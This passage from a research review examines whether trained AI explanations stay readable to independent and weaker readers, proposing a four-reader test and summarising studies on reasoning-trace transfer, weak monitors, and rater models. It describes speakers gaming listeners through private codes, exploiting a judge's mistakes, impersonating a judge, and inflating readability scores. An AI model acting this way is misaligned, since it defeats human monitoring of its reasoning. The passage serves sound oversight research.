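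Theoretical work supports this account. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites one analysis in which the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and another in which the improvement grows with the disagreement between the two. Researchers can discourage imitation by stopping training early or by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, as Burns and colleagues did. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites experiments in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

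A change in the data can also eliminate the student's advantage over its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers whose supervisor had learned from clean images but had to label distorted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

PGR figures from different studies may use different baselines. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, or (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63). Their lower baseline, 72.63%, is the accuracy of a strong solver trained on the judge's verdicts alone, rather than the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%. With the judge's accuracy as the baseline, the same debate result would give a PGR of about 76%. Khan and colleagues report a PGR of about 60% for debate, using as their baseline a judge that had neither the story nor any arguments.

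These experiments show that a strong model trained by a weak supervisor can be more accurate than the supervisor, but not that it can explain its answers or that a weak model would understand the explanation. The student only has to produce a label, so a student with a PGR of 100% could still write explanations that no one could follow.

The account of imitation suggests that a judge's scattered mistakes mainly slow the speaker's learning, but a consistent preference for long or confident text can teach the speaker to write explanations that way. This risk is probably greater with a judge than with fixed labels, which contain only the mistakes the supervisor happened to make. A speaker in reinforcement learning keeps writing new arguments and can find some that cause the judge to make mistakes it would never make on ordinary text.

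## Testing who else can read the explanation

A speaker's reward measures how well its text works on one listener. A clear explanation, a private code, and a trick that exploits the listener's mistakes can all earn the same score. To tell them apart, a designer can freeze the speaker, collect its explanations, and give the same texts to readers that took no part in its training.

### The four-reader test

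The test has five steps:

1. Have the frozen speaker explain several hundred new cases, and leave the texts unedited.
2. Choose four readers: the listener from training, an independent listener of equal strength, a weaker model, and people with a time limit.
3. Ask every reader the same question about each case, with the same background material, both with and without the explanation. Different people should do the two versions, because nobody can unread an explanation.
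4. Count correct answers, not approval. If half the solutions are wrong, a judge that accepts everything gives the speaker a perfect reward but gets half its verdicts wrong.
5. Repeat the test with explanations from the starting model, and from a copy trained for just as long with no listener in its reward.

The independent listener should match the training listener's accuracy on ordinary explanations. It should come from a different model family if possible, since related models may share odd responses to the same wording. Earlier studies each used part of this design. Dingeto swapped in an independent reconstructor, Karvonen and colleagues used five simulators, and Kirchner and colleagues ran 45-second tests with people.

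Suppose a chatbot has refused some harmless requests, and the reader must pick which of four edits would have made it comply. With invented numbers, the share of correct answers might be:

| Source of explanations (invented numbers) | Training listener | Independent listener | Weaker model | People, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Starting model | 70% | 70% | 55% | 60% |
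| Speaker A | 95% | 43% | 31% | 36% |
| Speaker B | 92% | 90% | 38% | 42% |
| Speaker C | 44% | 41% | 30% | 34% |

Speaker A has probably developed a private code. Its explanations add 55 points to the training listener's accuracy but only 3 points to an equally strong listener's. For example, it might write "walrus" whenever a single word in the request caused the refusal.

Speaker B seems to rely on terse cues, such as "The word." Both strong listeners can fill in the rest, but the weaker model and the people mostly cannot. People scored 60% with the starting model's explanations, so the task itself was not too hard for them. Training with B's listener lowered people's scores by 18 points and raised the independent listener's by 20.

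Speaker C's explanations hardly help even the listener it trained with, so their content has degraded. If C still earned a high reward, it was probably winning approval without giving useful information, like the solver that impersonated its judge.

A real speaker may have more than one of these problems, and two follow-up tests can help tell them apart. Giving the weaker readers the missing background, such as the original request, should make a terse cue usable but won't help much with a private code. Giving people unlimited time shows whether a text is impossible to follow or just slow to read.

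With 200 human answers in each cell, the difference between 42% and 35% has a standard error of about 5 points, so B's benefit to people could easily be chance. The 18-point drop from the starting model is more than three times its standard error. Repeated answers from the same person would make both results less certain.

People can also answer questions that show where they got lost. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants summarised a model's strategy and named steps they thought unnecessary, while the software recorded how long they took. The test's designer should decide beforehand whether people may look things up. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) searched the web to check a model's reasoning, which they could not do in a one-minute test.

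### Transfer utility

The weaker-model column is easy to fill when the explanation is a *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Roytburg and colleagues measured *transfer utility*, how well a weak model can finish a problem from the opening of another model's trace. They cut each trace at every third sentence, gave the weak model each opening as the start of its own answer, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens.

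The first-order score is the weak model's average accuracy across openings of different lengths:

first-order score = average, over x = 2%, 4%, …, 100%, of accuracy after the first x% of the trace

If there were only four openings and the weak model scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the first-order score would be 50%.

A trace could score highly by giving the answer in its first sentence. The second-order score detects this by measuring how evenly the useful information is spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces for which the weak model first succeeds at point x. With 50 possible points,

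second-order score = − Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

This score is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point and 1 if it is equally likely at all 50 points. In the example with four openings, the divisor would be log 4. If half the first successes came at the first opening and half at the last, the score would be log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. The calculation leaves out traces from which the weak model never succeeds. A model whose traces rarely help could therefore still have a high second-order score, so the two scores are best read together.

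Roytburg and colleagues applied these measures to 84,396 traces from 12 open models, covering competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Six of the models show how varied the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | First-order rank | Second-order rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
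| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Adjusting for length barely changed the negative correlation between accuracy and transfer mentioned earlier, from −0.39 to −0.37. Longer traces tended to transfer better, but length did not determine the ranking. Answers that appeared early in the traces did not determine it either. When Roytburg and colleagues used only openings in which the correct answer had not yet appeared, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.84 on average.

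The rankings were also stable across recipients. Models stronger than the small ones already described, including some reasoning models, gave rankings that correlated with those from the 3.8-billion-parameter recipient at 0.74 to 0.93. The test still needs its strong-listener columns, because two readers can rank the same traces alike while one understands far more of them.

### When transfer predicts better checking

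A trace that helps a weak model continue might also help it notice mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to act as monitors and judge whether whole traces were correct. Some of the incorrect traces were natural failures, and in the others a stronger model had inserted an error and carried it through to the final answer.

In mathematics, first-order transfer predicted the monitor's *precision* well. Precision is the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong. For the 3.8-billion-parameter monitor, the correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Adjusting for length lowered these to 0.84 and 0.48.

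On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding correlation for inserted errors was 0.77, but it fell to −0.09 after adjusting for length. For natural errors, the unadjusted correlation was −0.71, so the monitor tended to be less precise when flagging traces from models with higher transfer.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge. A monitor can check a line of algebra against the lines before it, so a trace with more steps gives it more to check against. A claim about a chemical reaction may depend on a fact that isn't in the trace. The monitors' low overall scores on GPQA fit this account, but the researchers didn't test it directly, for example by supplying the missing facts. On the logic puzzles, transfer predicted precision, with a correlation of 0.82 for inserted errors, but not how many of the wrong traces the monitor caught.

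All of this evidence is correlational. The 12 models differ in size, training and style, and any of these could affect both transfer and monitoring. So training a model to score higher on transfer might not make its mistakes easier to find.

### Training for transfer

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned a similar measure into a reward. The speaker was Qwen2.5-7B, and the listener, which they call the receiver, was usually a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The receiver continued from a randomly chosen opening of between 30% and 90% of the speaker's reasoning. Apart from a component for correct formatting, the reward was

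reward = 0.1 × [speaker's answer is right] + 1.0 × [receiver's answer is right]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The receiver's success therefore counted ten times as much as the speaker's own. Lee and colleagues measured the speaker's accuracy on single attempts at 500 mathematics problems, and its accuracy when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts:

| Receiver during training | Single attempt | Most common of 64 |
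|---|---|---|
| None, rewarded for correctness | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 77.0% | 84.2% |

Doubling the size of the Qwen receiver changed accuracy on single attempts less than replacing it with a Llama model of about the same size. As with judges, parameter count poorly predicted a listener's usefulness. In a separate run with a Llama speaker and a Llama receiver, the transfer reward lowered accuracy on single attempts from 50.0% to 45.0% but raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 59.8% to 63.4%. The legibility tax may exist only in some settings.

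The receiver's success with the speaker's partial reasoning rose during this training. It fell in the later stages of training for correctness alone, even though the speaker's accuracy held steady. But Lee and colleagues measured the speaker's progress with the kind of receiver that had supplied the reward, which covers only the first column of the four-reader test. The speaker could have gained some of this reward by revealing the answer earlier. The second-order score would be a useful check for this, and Roytburg and colleagues suggest a similar use for it in detecting cheating in prover-verifier games.

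### Agreement between models

Models that read the same explanation may agree on an answer without understanding the problem any better. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had a model remove explicit statements of the answer from explanations, then passed the explanations between five other reasoning models. On medical calculations, sharing explanations raised the models' agreement from 25% to 66%, but some of that agreement was on wrong answers.

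The effect on accuracy depended on which model wrote the explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14% with its own reasoning and 34% with reasoning from the much larger QwQ-32B. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model. A strong reader can therefore follow a bad explanation to the wrong answer, so the test has to compare the answers of the training listener and the independent listener with the correct answer, not just with each other.

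Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate explanations from four sources. Sources whose explanations produced more agreement between models tended to receive better ratings. This is weak evidence, because two rankings of only four items match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

One comparison in the study gives less support for using models as substitutes for people. Explanations from GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-32B led the five models to almost the same average accuracy, 39% and 38%, but people rated the GPT-OSS explanations significantly less clear. These ratings measure perceived clarity, since the raters did not have to use the explanations to do the calculations and many lacked the medical knowledge to do them.

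### Asking a strong model for a rating

Asking a capable model how readable a trace is takes less work than testing several readers. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt for this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model scores the trace from 0 to 4 on *legibility*, which is whether a person could follow the text, and on *coverage*, which is whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

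In one of their examples, the task is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The answer "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the step that produces 25. A complete derivation in German in response to an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rated GPT-OSS-120B on difficult problems it had solved, giving it 99.7% of the available points for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. Yet GPT-OSS-120B ranked eleventh of 12 for transfer. Both results may be right, since a trace can contain enough for a strong reader but too little for a weak one, as Speaker B's explanations did. But the two studies used different problems, and a rater judges the text without having to use it.

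A strong rater could easily overestimate what people can read. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability affects which missing steps it will accept in a trace. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the legibility score of Qwen3-235B fell from 97.3% to 93.6% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 99.2% to 97.8%. The other three models' scores barely changed, so this is only weak evidence of the problem.

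The researchers checked the rater by damaging good traces, for instance by deleting steps or replacing words with nonsense, and its scores fell as expected. This shows the rater can detect severe damage, but not that a score of 99% means people will understand the text. Testing that would require having people use the same traces for a task. Emmons and colleagues also advise against using the ratings as a training reward, because a model might learn to raise its score without making its traces more readable.

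### Garbled reasoning without a listener

A model's reasoning can become strange even when no listener affects the reward. A comment on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter compares this to language drift, arguing that nothing in training encouraged a humanlike style. That guess is plausible, but the comment includes no experiment to test it.

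The measured evidence that models' reasoning is illegible has become weaker. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o rate the illegibility of several models' reasoning, with higher scores meaning less readable text, and reported an average of 4.30 for DeepSeek-R1. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with R1 running on a different company's servers and reported an average of 2.28. In Jose's data, 20% of responses scored 7 or more, but none in the repeat scored above 5.

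The model also answered 40.5% of questions correctly on the new servers, up from 36.6%, which suggests the original company had not been running it properly. Jose accepted this criticism. He also mentioned feedback that the rater had exaggerated how illegible some text was when it was only hard to follow, so a strong rater can underestimate readability as well as overestimate it. Anyone comparing speakers should first check that each performs as well as expected on ordinary problems.

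Training without a listener can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. Their main score was a monitor's recall times its specificity, similar to the score Hase and Potts used for planted hints but without the square root. When the models trained on mathematics problems, this score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. With a broader mixture of data, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

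Because of these changes, the four-reader test includes a copy trained without a listener. A designer who compared the speaker only with the starting model might conclude that the listener caused an early improvement or a later decline that would have happened anyway.

### Readable text that misleads

An explanation can pass the four-reader test without being faithful, because readers may use it successfully and still be wrong about which parts affected the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify those parts in a model's reasoning about simple arithmetic problems. They showed 80 people a sentence from the reasoning and four earlier sentences, and asked which one of the four, if deleted, would have changed what the model wrote at that point. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared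 with 25% for guessing.

Model judges have similar trouble. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reran a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. They then calculated

importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

In one trace, the model wrote two sentences suspecting that it had made an error. They sound equally important, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The best judge not trained for the task scored only a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training helped judges considerably when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was right.

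### A small model in place of a person

The weaker-model column would be more useful if it predicted the human one, but *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The researchers trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about when events happened, and separately asked people to rate the same kinds of reasoning, with 25 people for each kind.

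Three of the four models became most accurate when they trained on DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, but people rated that reasoning the hardest to understand. It scored 3.46 out of 5 for whether people understood it, compared with 4.55 for summaries of it, and 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.87. Training on a text is different from reading it, but R1 also ranked third for first-order transfer, where the small models had to use the text as they read it.

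A small model may lack facts that any chemist would have, which could explain why transfer failed to predict monitoring on GPQA. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers on whether an answer covered the right legal issues, while weaker open models agreed less. If the intended reader is an expert, a weak model may be a worse substitute than a strong one.

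A small model processes a whole trace however long it is, but a person may stop partway through a long one. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for transfer, wrote 5,716 tokens per trace on average. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 18 minutes to read a trace of that length, and would get through less than 6% of it in 60 seconds.

People may also give up sooner than models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared attempts at the same visual puzzles and found that people's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer. The study didn't test reading explanations, but someone who abandons a difficult puzzle might also abandon a difficult explanation.

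Finally, repetition seems to be a bigger problem for people than for small models. Three of the five best models for first-order transfer, including R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, wrote traces in which 16% to 31% of sentences nearly repeated an earlier one. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* complained that long, repetitive reasoning was hard to keep in mind, though one of them used repetition as a clue to where the model had gone wrong. A small model may benefit from reading a step several times, or at least not be hurt much by it.

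A designer can measure these differences before using a small model in place of human readers. People and the model should read the same hundred or so explanations from several speakers, including some explanations with deliberate errors. The model is a reasonable substitute if it ranks the speakers as people do and tends to succeed on the same cases. Hong and Roth's simulators would have failed this check because their predictions often differed from the volunteers'. If the small model is also the listener used in training, the designer should repeat the comparison during training, because the speaker may learn to write text that works for the model but not for people.
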